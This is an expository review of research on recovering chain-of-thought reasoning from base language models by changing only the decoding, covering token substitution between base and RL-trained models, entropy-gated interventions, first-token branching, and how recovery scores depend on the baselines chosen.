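# Getting chain-of-thought reasoning from base language models by changing only the decoding

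## Base models, reasoning training and how recovery is measured

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the step-by-step working that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers usually get it by taking a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and training it further until it writes long solutions to mathematics and programming problems and checks its own steps. Several research groups have got similar working out of base models without changing their weights, by altering the procedure that picks each next word. Their results bear on a dispute over whether reasoning training teaches a model something new or mostly makes it do more often what it could already do.

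### From probabilities to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. Later probabilities depend on the tokens already picked, so one different word near the start can lead to an entirely different response.

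Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are usually adjusted first. The most common adjustment is temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 60% and 40% to about 69% and 31%. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as T falls towards zero, and becomes more random as T rises above 1. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens before drawing. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Entropy measures that spread, and is high when many continuations are about equally likely.

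These settings affect scores a good deal. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning-trained models on three mathematics benchmarks, varying one setting at a time. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Papers in this area often use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

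Prefilling works differently. The experimenter supplies the first tokens of the response and lets the model continue from there. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, put the idea in one line of probability. For a prompt x, an opening c and a continuation y,

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c).

The first factor is the probability that the model opens with c, and the second is the probability of the continuation given c. Prefilling fixes c and leaves the second factor unchanged. A good opening may have a low probability under the base model and still lead to good reasoning when prefilled.

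### What the training adds

A base model continues text, so it may continue a question without answering it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to a range of base models and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. When the prompt contained only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had included question-and-answer text in the pretraining data. The term "base model" is therefore less precise than it sounds, especially now that developers often add synthetic reasoning text during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data.

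Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a response, and the program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. The response gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same question. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable.

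The model thus learns from its own attempts. Liu and colleagues point out that if a base model never samples a correct answer, the algorithm has no signal for improving it.

Distillation by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not have this restriction. A stronger model, the teacher, writes long chains of thought, and the developer trains a weaker model, the student, to predict them token by token. These chains can contain steps that the student would hardly ever have sampled. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with RLVR on Qwen2.5-32B and found that SFT shifted the next-token probabilities at many more positions in the text.

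Accuracy rises after RLVR for several reasons. The trained model answers the question instead of continuing it, and puts the answer where the grader can extract it. With one standard prompt, Wang and colleagues could extract no answer from 94% of the responses of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. On problems that the base model sometimes solves, training makes the successful responses more likely. The trained model also tends to write more. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 6,504 tokens per response on competition problems, compared with 3,248 for the base model, and wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3.

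Such habits can appear before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found "Aha" and "wait" in the responses of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that the company DeepSeek trained to make its reasoning model R1-Zero. They also found that more self-reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

If a base model can write the same reasoning as a trained model when only its decoding changes, then training may have changed what the model tends to do more than what it can do. Wang and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly. It is fairly hard to test, because we can observe a model's abilities only through its output under some decoding procedure.

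### One attempt and many attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n responses per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), and average over the problems. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The two measures can be very different for the same model. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256 is about 92%.

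Most of the experiments use three mathematics benchmarks:

- GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, all school-level word problems.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies 30 much harder problems a year.

None of the three tests is still hard for frontier models. Wang and colleagues found that the fully trained Qwen3-14B scored 96.8% on MATH-500 with its thinking mode on. The tests remain useful here because small base models do badly on them, which leaves a gap between base and fully trained models to explain.

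The best-known result on that gap comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions as k grew. On MATH-500, GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.5% to 74.4%. At k = 256 the base model reached 96.2% and the trained model 97.2%, so the trained model's lead shrank from 40 points to one. On 821 harder problems from Omni-MATH, the base model was slightly ahead at k = 256, with 69.1% to the trained model's 68.3%. Training for 450 steps instead of 150 widened that difference, raising the trained model's pass@1 from 25.1% to 28.3% but lowering its pass@256 to 63.9%. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

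With hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer, some wrong solutions will end on the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the problems that the models solved least often. On GSM8K the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and on AIME for five of the six clear cases. These samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. The base models also succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, far too few for random typing, which would solve every problem only if k were vastly larger.

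Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer model. Their RL-trained Qwen3-4B led its base model by 8.4 to 9.5 points on 120 AIME problems at every reported k up to 64, but the two were level at k = 256 (61.40% and 61.64%).

This result does not hold for all reinforcement learning (RL), or for distillation. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model stayed above its base at every k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a form of RL that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 over the base for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method samples many responses to find problems at the edge of what the model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies RL. The guidance brings in outside material, much as distillation does, so the result is consistent with the 2025 finding about models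 that learn only from their own samples.

Even when a model has a high pass@256, someone with the answer key still has to pick out a correct response from the 256. To recover reasoning, a decoding method has to raise pass@1 without using the key.

### Recovery, and how a weak baseline inflates it

Recovery is the share of the trained model's gain that a method obtains without the training:

recovery = (method accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy).

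In a hypothetical case, a base model gets 40% of the problems right, its reasoning-trained version gets 80%, and the base model with a new decoding method gets 70%. The method covers 30 of the 40 points between the two models, so its recovery is 75%. If a better prompt had raised the plain base model to 60% and the other two scores had stayed the same, the method would have covered 10 of 20 points, and its recovery would have been 50%.

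Recovery equals 1 − (trained accuracy − method accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy). A lower base accuracy increases the denominator but doesn't change the numerator, so any method that falls short of the trained model gets a higher recovery score against a weaker baseline.

The choice of baseline also changes the recovery in real results. Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling, a method that favours responses to which the base model gives a high probability as a whole, on the 2025 AIME. It scored 13.75%, and the RL-trained model scored 22.92%. The recovery is 31% if the baseline is ordinary sampling from the base model, which scored 9.58%, but only 4% if it is greedy decoding, which scored 13.33%. The greedy score comes from a single run over 30 problems, in which the model got four right. If it had got three right, the recovery would have been 29%. Neither baseline is wrong,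 but a reader who saw only one of the percentages would misjudge how much confidence to place in it.

The prompt can matter even more than the decoding. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining, on MATH-500 in four ways, with greedy decoding each time:

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Template from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 50.6% |
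| Four worked examples | 61.6% |
| The bare question | 69.0% |

A researcher who took 50.6% as the baseline would credit a new method with 18 points that could be gained just by deleting the template. Qwen3-14B-Base varies less, but Wang and colleagues still got 72.2%, 55.3% and 52.3% from it on the same benchmark with three ordinary prompts.

Trained models also depend on the prompt. An RL-trained Olmo-3-32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 89.7% with the prompt used in its training and 54.3% with another. An unsuitable prompt also inflates recovery by lowering the trained model's score, against which recovery is measured.

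Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that weak baselines have misled the field. They took seven widely shared papers on RL for language models and compared the reported base scores with those from official releases or standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported base scores well below these, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than a properly measured base model. The fixes were ordinary, such as using the right answer format, the recommended temperature, the same output limit and a few worked examples. However, the comparison uses trained scores from one evaluation and base scores from another, and a more generous evaluation might have raised both. It gives good reason to doubt the size of the reported gains but doesn't show that there were none.

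Recovery estimates are also noisy. In a single year's AIME set, one problem is worth 3.3 points. When the base and trained models are 13 points apart, as in the power-sampling case, one more or one fewer correct answer changes recovery by about 25 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores varied with the random seed by a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Even with 16 responses to each of 60 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues report a recovery of 92.1% for one method with a 95% interval from 75.6% to 121.2%. Recovery can exceed 100%, which means the method beat the trained model.

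### What a method borrows

Two methods with the same recovery can still support different conclusions, depending on what each takes from a trained model.

Some decoding methods use only the probabilities that the base model computes and need no model trained for reasoning. A method can try several first tokens and compare the responses that follow, or resample parts of a response to find a more likely response overall. This may take a lot of extra computation.

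Other methods find a fixed word once and reuse it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their RL-trained model usually opened with "Alright", so they prefilled that word in the base model's responses. The choice of word carries a little information from the trained model, but the base model writes everything after it. The word can also be chosen without a trained model, as when Wang and colleagues searched among openings that are already probable under the base model. Rules that insert "Wait" at set points are also in this group.

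The remaining methods use the trained model's signals throughout generation. Zhang et al. and Meng et al. let the base model write most of a response and substitute the trained model's token where the two models diverge. Steering also depends on training, because it adds directions taken from a reasoning model to the base model's internal activations.

Only methods that take nothing from outside the base model except, at most, a fixed word count as decoding with the base model alone. If a base model reasons well after being given one word, that reasoning comes from its own weights, and training was not necessary to produce it. Substituting the trained model's tokens cannot show this, because those tokens may carry what the training taught, but it can show where in a response the trained model's choices make the difference.

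The text of a response does not always show whether a method consulted the trained model. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues used the trained model only to locate the places where the two models' predictions differ, and inserted the base model's most probable token at each one. Apart from the prefilled opening, every token in those responses comes from the base model. The variant still belongs with the methods that consult the trained model, because that model had to run at every step to determine where to intervene.

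## Copying the trained model's tokens where the two models differ

A base model and its reasoning-trained version can assign different probabilities to the next token of the same unfinished response. Comparing these probabilities at each position shows where training changed the model's predictions. To measure how much these changes matter, researchers let the base model generate a response but take some of the tokens from the trained model.

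### How often the two models differ

The comparison needs a measure of distance between two probability distributions. *Sparse but Critical* uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which builds on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the possible next tokens v,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and infinite if q gives no probability to a token that p allows. JS divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. If p_B is the base model's distribution, p_R is the trained model's, and m = (p_B + p_R)/2, then

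JS(p_B, p_R) = ½ KL(p_B ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_R ‖ m).

The divergence lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69). For example, suppose the base model gives 60% to "So" and 40% to "But", while the trained model gives them 40% and 60%. The divergence is only about 0.02, although the most probable token has changed. If the probabilities are instead 90% and 10% in the base model and 10% and 90% in the trained model, the divergence is about 0.37.

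Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it: SimpleRL, trained using GRPO with its usual constraints, and DAPO, trained using a looser variant that drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every 2024 AIME problem, and the researchers computed its divergence from the base model at each token position. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

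The researchers computed these figures after cutting each distribution to its top-p set with p = 0.7, the setting they also used to generate the text. The cut makes some divergences exactly zero. If both models give the same token a probability of at least 70%, only that token remains in each distribution, so the divergence is zero even if one model gave it 71% and the other 99%. But the divergence stayed near zero at the great majority of positions when the researchers repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions, so the cut does not explain the result.

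The average divergence is highest near the start of a response, falls through the middle, and rises a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Wang and colleagues also found a peak at the first two tokens in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. Individual responses are less regular, with large differences scattered throughout. The token itself is a poor predictor of divergence. For example, "the" is among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models hardly differ at most of its occurrences.

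Meng and colleagues found that SFT on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1 caused denser shifts throughout the response, again with an early peak. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data and training steps, SFT changed the model's weights about 2.4 times as much as RL did. Copying a few tokens may therefore work less well for distilled models, since there are more differences to copy.

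Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They had each base model answer the MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding, and recorded the trained model's most probable token at every position. They call a position "reranked" if that token differs from the base model's top token but is among the base model's five most probable, and "shifted" if it is outside those five. One of the four trained models was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm from which GRPO derives.

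| Base model and RL algorithm | Reranked | Shifted | Mean base-model rank of the trained model's token | Entropy at reranked positions, relative to unchanged ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 8.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 12.6 times |

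The two models' top tokens differ at about 1% to 4% of positions, and there the trained model's top token is usually the base model's second-ranked token. The paper's text says that no position was shifted in any pair, but its table lists shifted positions in all four pairs, making up roughly 1% to 3% of the disagreements. At a rate of 0.12%, a response of 1,000 tokens contains about one shifted position. A single token can change everything after it, so the discrepancy matters even though shifted positions are rare.

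*Sparse but Critical* has similar results for larger models. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. At about 30% of these positions, the two models had the same top token, and training had changed only the probabilities. About 5% of the trained model's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1% under DAPO, and almost none did under SimpleRL.

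### Swapping tokens during generation

These measurements cannot show whether the differences matter for accuracy. The models might differ in wording at the marked positions and owe the gain to many tiny changes elsewhere. Meng and colleagues tested this by mixing the two models within a response, a procedure they call cross-sampling. Forward cross-sampling adds the trained model's tokens to the base model's responses:

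1. Both models read the problem and the response so far, and compute their probabilities for the next token.
2. If the JS divergence exceeds a fixed threshold, the procedure samples the next token from the trained model. Otherwise it samples from the base model.
3. The procedure adds the token to the text that both models read, and starts again from step 1.
4. Once the trained model has supplied k tokens, the base model finishes the response alone.

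The researchers raised k, the intervention budget, from zero to see how accuracy grows with the trained model's help. In reverse cross-sampling, the trained model generates the text and the base model supplies up to k tokens.

Some interventions change nothing because the two models pick the same token. With SimpleRL on the 2024 AIME, for example, the trained model chose the token about 75 times per response, but its choice differed from the base model's only about 38 times. The counts below exclude identical swaps and give the approximate number of substitutions at which accuracy reached the trained model's level (forward) or fell to the base model's (reverse).

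| Test | Trained model | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Share of response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% to over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% to over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% to over 14% |
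| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5% to over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32% to under 4.5% |

On the 2024 problems, the forward substitutions recovered at least 97% of the gain for both trained models. On the 2025 problems, the mixtures scored slightly higher than the trained models. The difference for SimpleRL was less than half a problem out of 30, so I would not read much into it.

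"Sparse" could be misleading for DAPO, where 7.8% of tokens change. That is about one token in 13, or roughly one per sentence. The base model still generates most of the text, but with frequent corrections.

Meng and colleagues also replaced tokens at random positions with DAPO's choices, and accuracy rose much more slowly for the same number of replacements. This is expected from the measurements, since the two models would have written nearly the same thing at most positions. The result confirms that high-divergence positions account for more of the gain than an equal number of other positions.

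Part of the forward result follows from the procedure itself. Without a budget, a lower threshold hands more positions to the trained model, and at a threshold of zero the mixture behaves exactly like the trained model. The paper proves a bound for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence in place of JS:

KL(P_mix ‖ P_R) ≤ ε × E[N₀].

Here P_mix and P_R are the probabilities that the mixture and the trained model give to whole responses, ε is the threshold, and E[N₀] is the expected number of tokens the mixture takes from the base model. The bound explains why the mixture approaches the trained model as ε falls, but it is loose at practical settings. With a threshold of 0.03 and 1,000 tokens from the base model, it allows a divergence of 30, which guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. The high recovery is therefore an empirical result that does not follow from the bound, though it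 is not very surprising when most of the ignored differences are near zero.

The results at small budgets are more informative, because the base model then has to finish the response without help, including at places where the trained model would still have chosen differently. Accuracy rose after the first few substitutions and kept rising smoothly as the budget grew. The base model can evidently continue some good solutions that it would rarely have started.

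The reverse results show how fragile the gain is. About 29 tokens from the base model brought SimpleRL down to base accuracy, although the trained model wrote everything else. Most of the inserted tokens look reasonable, and a reader would often consider them interchangeable with the ones they replaced. But accuracy may also have fallen because the procedure inserts tokens where they are likely to be improbable under the trained model, and a model may do badly after any series of improbable tokens. A control that inserted equally improbable tokens from another source would separate this general disruption from the loss of the trained model's choices.

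### Why the greedy oracle had to match

Akgül and colleagues ran their own substitution experiment on the four pairs of models in the first table. The base model wrote with greedy decoding, and the researchers compared three ways of intervening:

- **Oracle substitution** inserts the trained model's top token wherever it differs from the base model's.
- **Random substitution** inserts a random alternative from the base model's 20 most probable tokens at the positions where the models disagree.
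- **Entropy-gated substitution** inserts the trained model's top token wherever the base model's entropy exceeds 1.2, whether or not the models disagree there.

The oracle matched the trained model's accuracy exactly in all four pairs and changed only 1.0% to 4.1% of tokens. Akgül and colleagues conclude that a tiny set of token choices accounts for the trained model's entire advantage.

The match is almost logically necessary, though. When the two models' top tokens differ, the oracle writes the trained model's. When they agree, it writes the base model's, which is the same token. So the oracle always writes the trained model's top token. Since the oracle and the trained model start from the same prompt, they have the same text to continue at every step, and the oracle's response is the trained model's greedy response.

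This would hold for any two models that share a vocabulary. If RL had taught the model a new kind of mathematics, the oracle would still have recovered 100% of the gain. The match therefore does not show whether training taught something new or brought out an ability the base model already had. The small share of changed tokens is informative, but it measures how often the models disagree, which the first table already gives.

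The match may not be quite exact. Two tokens can be so nearly tied that rounding decides between them. The paper also treats the oracle's positions as the same as the reranked ones. If the oracle really skipped the shifted positions, the base model's token would remain there, and the rest of the response could change.

Cross-sampling avoids the strict identity because it samples tokens and ignores differences below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues' RL-REPLACE decoder also avoids it, by taking the trained model's top token where the two models disagree and sampling from the base model everywhere else.

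Random substitution is a real test because the procedure does not determine its result in advance. It did no better than the base model alone and often did worse, so departing from the base model's first choice at these positions does not help in itself. However, random substitution is a rather weak control. If the draw is uniform, the inserted token has an average rank of about 11 in the base model's list, compared with just over 2 for the trained model's token. Inserting the base model's second choice would be a fairer comparison.

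The entropy gate is the most informative of the three conditions because it can miss positions where the models disagree. If the base model's entropy at such a position is below the threshold, the base model's token stays, and the response can then diverge from the trained model's. The gate still matched the trained model for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and came close for the PPO version. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, it did much better than the base model but fell short of the trained model. It inserted the trained model's token at 1.2% to 8.3% of positions.

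The gate that Akgül and colleagues describe as "fully teacher-free" chooses positions without the trained model (the teacher), but the token at each chosen position still comes from the teacher. The experiment therefore shows that the base model's entropy helps to find the important positions, but not whether the base model could have chosen the right token there.

### Undecided or confident positions

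The entropy gate's success supports a broader claim in the same paper, that RL makes its changes at "decision points" where the base model is undecided. As evidence, Akgül and colleagues report that entropy was 7.6 to 12.6 times as high at reranked positions as at unchanged ones.

Almost any small adjustment to a base model's weights, useful or not, would produce part of that ratio, because it would change the ranking most often where the top tokens have similar probabilities. A tiny adjustment can reverse the order of two tokens at 51% and 49%, but reversing 95% and 3% takes a large one. The ratio is also an average, so some changes could still occur at positions where the base model is confident.

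Meng and colleagues found that DAPO training had overridden some of the base model's confident predictions, since many of the positions with high divergence were ones where the base model had low entropy. With SimpleRL, the base model was undecided at most of the high-divergence positions. The training algorithm seems to be responsible for at least some of this difference. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, changing only the limit on how far a token's probability could rise in an update, the looser limit produced a larger share of changes at low-entropy positions.

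This removes much of the apparent conflict. None of the four trained models that Akgül and colleagues measured came from DAPO. The description in terms of undecided positions fits SimpleRL in both papers, but it is too narrow for RL in general.

A more direct test comes from Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. (Several researchers worked on both this paper and *Sparse but Critical*, so the two are not independent.) They sampled each token from the base model and replaced it with a sample from the trained model if it met one of these criteria:

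- The base model's entropy is above a threshold.
- The KL divergence between the two models, averaged over both directions, is above a threshold.
- The trained model gives the sampled token a much lower probability than the base model does. At one setting, for instance, the trained model's probability has to be less than about 61% of the base model's.
- A random draw selects the position, as a control.

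They tried this on the 2024 AIME with DAPO, with a PPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, and with a GRPO-trained version of Qwen3-14B-Base. Each of the three deliberate criteria could bring the base model to the trained model's accuracy by replacing between 5% and 30% of tokens. Comparing the probabilities of the sampled token needed the fewest replacements, KL divergence needed more, and entropy needed the most. Random positions did much worse. With the probability criterion, replacing 8.8% of tokens brought the base model to 52.0%, compared with 52.6% for DAPO itself. (DAPO scored 44.8% in the cross-sampling experiment, which stopped responses at 8,000 tokens. Here the limit was 20,000.)

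The result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' suggestion that changes may extend beyond high-entropy positions, but does not establish it. Selecting positions by entropy could require more replacements simply because the base model often has high entropy where the trained model has a similar distribution, so replacements there are wasted. The other two criteria avoid this problem because they use the trained model to select positions.

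When each criterion replaced about 8% of tokens, the tokens inserted using entropy included more transition words, such as "Thus" and "need", while those inserted using the other two criteria included more mathematical symbols and terms. The mathematical tokens may mark places where the base model was confident but about to make a mistake. One could test this by replacing tokens only where the models disagree and the base model's entropy is low, then measuring how much of the gain that recovers.

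The base model's entropy is a useful but imprecise guide to where a decoding method should intervene. A rule that intervenes only where that entropy is high would cover most of the positions that a conservative form of RL changes. It would miss some of the positions that DAPO changes, and DAPO produced the much larger gain.

### What a decoding rule would have to do

A method without the trained model would have to find the positions that matter and choose better tokens there. Entropy helps find the positions, but choosing the tokens is harder. The trained model's token is usually near the top of the base model's ranking, but it is rarely obvious from the ranking that it should replace the first choice.

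The base model could still be very unlikely to write the whole improved response, even though nearly every token in it was available. If a solution required 38 particular choices, each of which the base model makes half the time, it would make all 38 in about one response out of 275 billion. The odds are better on real problems, because many substitutions only change the wording and several routes lead to the same answer. The evidence that base models can reach most solutions comes from sampling them hundreds of times, as in the pass@k experiments, and the ranks of single tokens cannot replace it.

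Replacing tokens does not always help the base model. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on a few individual problems fell after a small number of replacements and recovered only after more. In some of these cases, the trained model had apparently introduced a token that the base model could not continue coherently. On other problems, accuracy stayed at zero however many tokens the researchers replaced.

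Akgül and colleagues tried to learn the right choices without RL. They sampled 20 responses to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved, and used them to train a small add-on to the model. At high-entropy positions, the training raised the probability of tokens from correct responses and lowered that of tokens from incorrect ones. Elsewhere it kept the probabilities close to the base model's. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to 50.2%, about the same as the 49.6% its SimpleRL version scored. Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.6%, compared with 73.2% for the PPO-trained version. The base model's own responses evidently contain enough information to improve many of its choices, once they are labeled correct or incorrect. But because the method needs those labels and changes the model's probabilities through training, it does not show that a decoding rule could find the same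 choices.

Sampling with both models can beat the trained model alone. Huang and colleagues multiplied the trained model's probability for each token by a small power of the ratio of the trained to the base probability, then sampled from the rescaled result at the selected positions. This exaggerates the changes made by training. On the 2024 AIME, nine of the ten settings they tried with DAPO beat the trained model, by up to 2.8 points.

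All of these substitution methods consult the trained model, so their high recovery scores are best treated as a target for methods that use only the base model's probabilities. The start of a response looks like a good place for those methods to begin, because the two models differ most there and the base model often already ranks the better token highly.

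## Branching over the first token

One way to change the start of a response using only the base model's own probabilities is to try several first tokens and continue the response from each. Wang and Zhou (2024) called this CoT-decoding in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. They found that base models that normally answered a school mathematics problem with just a number often worked through it if the response began with a less probable word.

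### Ten openings and a confidence score

Wang and Zhou put each question after "Q:" and let the model continue after "A:". They gave no worked examples and no instruction to reason. The decoding has four steps:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens.
2. Continue each of them with greedy decoding, which gives ten complete responses, or paths. The path from the most probable token is the ordinary greedy response.
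3. Find the final answer in each path (for mathematics problems, usually the last number) and compute the model's confidence in it.
4. Return the answer from the most confident path. Alternatively, add up the confidence of all the paths that reach the same answer, and return the answer with the highest total.

Confidence is the average gap between the two most probable tokens over the answer. If the answer in path k has n tokens, its confidence is

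Δ_k = (1/n) × Σ [p₁(t) − p₂(t)].

The sum runs over the positions t of the answer tokens. At each position, p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the highest and second-highest next-token probabilities, given the question and the path so far. For example, if p₁ exceeds p₂ by 0.04 at the first digit of "60" and by 0.02 at the second, the confidence is 0.03.

In one test problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs only 60% of that, and the model must find the price of 16 glasses. Eight cost $5 each and eight cost $3 each, so the total is $64. The greedy response of PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, was just "$60.00", with a confidence of 0.029. The paths from the second, third and eighth most probable tokens also gave 60, each with a confidence of at most 0.058. In the tenth path, which began with "We", the model calculated a full price of $80 for all 16 glasses, subtracted 40% of the price of eight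 of them ($16), and reached $64 with a confidence of 0.994. A majority vote would have returned 60, even though the four paths that gave 60 have a combined confidence of only 0.177.

The tenth path probably scores high because it has already calculated 64 by the time it states its answer, so the model only has to repeat the number. The greedy path has to produce a number without any working. If so, the score mainly detects whether an answer follows from written steps, and a wrong calculation can get a high score too. Wang and Zhou read the most confident path for each of the first 100 GSM8K questions and found a chain of thought in 88 of them. Choosing by confidence got 72 of the 100 questions right, so at least 16 of the chosen chains of thought ended in a wrong answer.

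Wang and Zhou also compared confidence with other ways of choosing among the ten paths. In their second task, year parity, the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year.

| How PaLM-2 Large's answer was chosen | GSM8K, first 100 questions | Year parity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Most probable of the ten paths | 37% | 55% |
| Most probable path per token | 51% | 57% |
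| Most confident answer | 72% | 95% |

Choosing the most probable path favours short responses, because every added token multiplies the probability by at most one. Averaging over the tokens removes much of that bias, which helps on GSM8K but not on year parity, where a chain of thought can be as short as "1964, an even year". The confidence score works on both tasks because it does not include the probability of anything before the answer.

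On the full GSM8K test set, branching raised the accuracy of PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, and that of Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, from 9.9% to 25.1%. Adding up the confidence of branches that reached the same answer brought these scores to 64.1% and 25.3%. Two later groups reproduced the effect on Mistral-7B, getting 21.9% and 25.8%.

### Why sampling and late branching help less

Ordinary sampling can also produce different first tokens, but it did much worse than branching over them. On GSM8K, sampling Mistral-7B at a temperature of 0.7 gave 7.5% accuracy, less than greedy decoding. Self-consistency, which samples several responses and takes a majority vote on the answer, reached 12.9% on Mistral-7B with ten responses and 40.6% on PaLM-2 Large. Wang and Zhou explain that the models tended strongly to answer directly, so the sampled responses mostly started in the same few ways.

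Suppose a useful first token has a probability of 1% and ranks tenth. Ten random samples have about a 10% chance of including it at all, and if they do, the other responses can outvote the one that starts with it. Branching over the top ten tokens always tries it, and the confidence score can then pick out the resulting response.

In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that branching had a smaller advantage over self-consistency. With ten paths each, branching scored 21.9% on Mistral-7B, 25.4% on Gemma-7B and 36.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, while self-consistency scored 16.3%, 17.2% and 28.5%. Greedy decoding scored between 10.5% and 17.9%.

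The useful first tokens often ranked low. Luo and colleagues tested 100 GSM8K questions that the greedy path got wrong. The second most probable token led to a correct answer on eight of them, the fifth on 23 and the tenth on 44. That 44% is higher than the accuracy of branching on any of the three models above, so these questions or the model must have been unusually favourable, and only the trend is worth relying on. The trend fits Wang and Zhou's finding that accuracy generally rose as they tried more first tokens. In the comparisons with RL-trained models, the trained model's token usually ranked second, but those comparisons covered newer models and every position in the response.

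The tokens already written limit what branching later in the response can change. In one of Wang and Zhou's examples, a response that had started with the wrong answer, "5", was much less likely to reach the right one. The best place to branch depends on the task, though. On year parity, branching partway through could still lead the model to state the year before judging whether it is even or odd.

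Luo and colleagues tested later branching on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, using Gemma-7B. Their procedure starts from several first tokens and can then go back and branch again within a path. Without the second branching, 52.7% of responses contained the correct phrase. Branching again at a random position gave 52.0%, and at a late position 51.8%. Branching again where the probability of the chosen token first fell below 20% gave 54.6%. The differences are small, but branching again seems to help slightly at a well-chosen early position and not at an arbitrary one.

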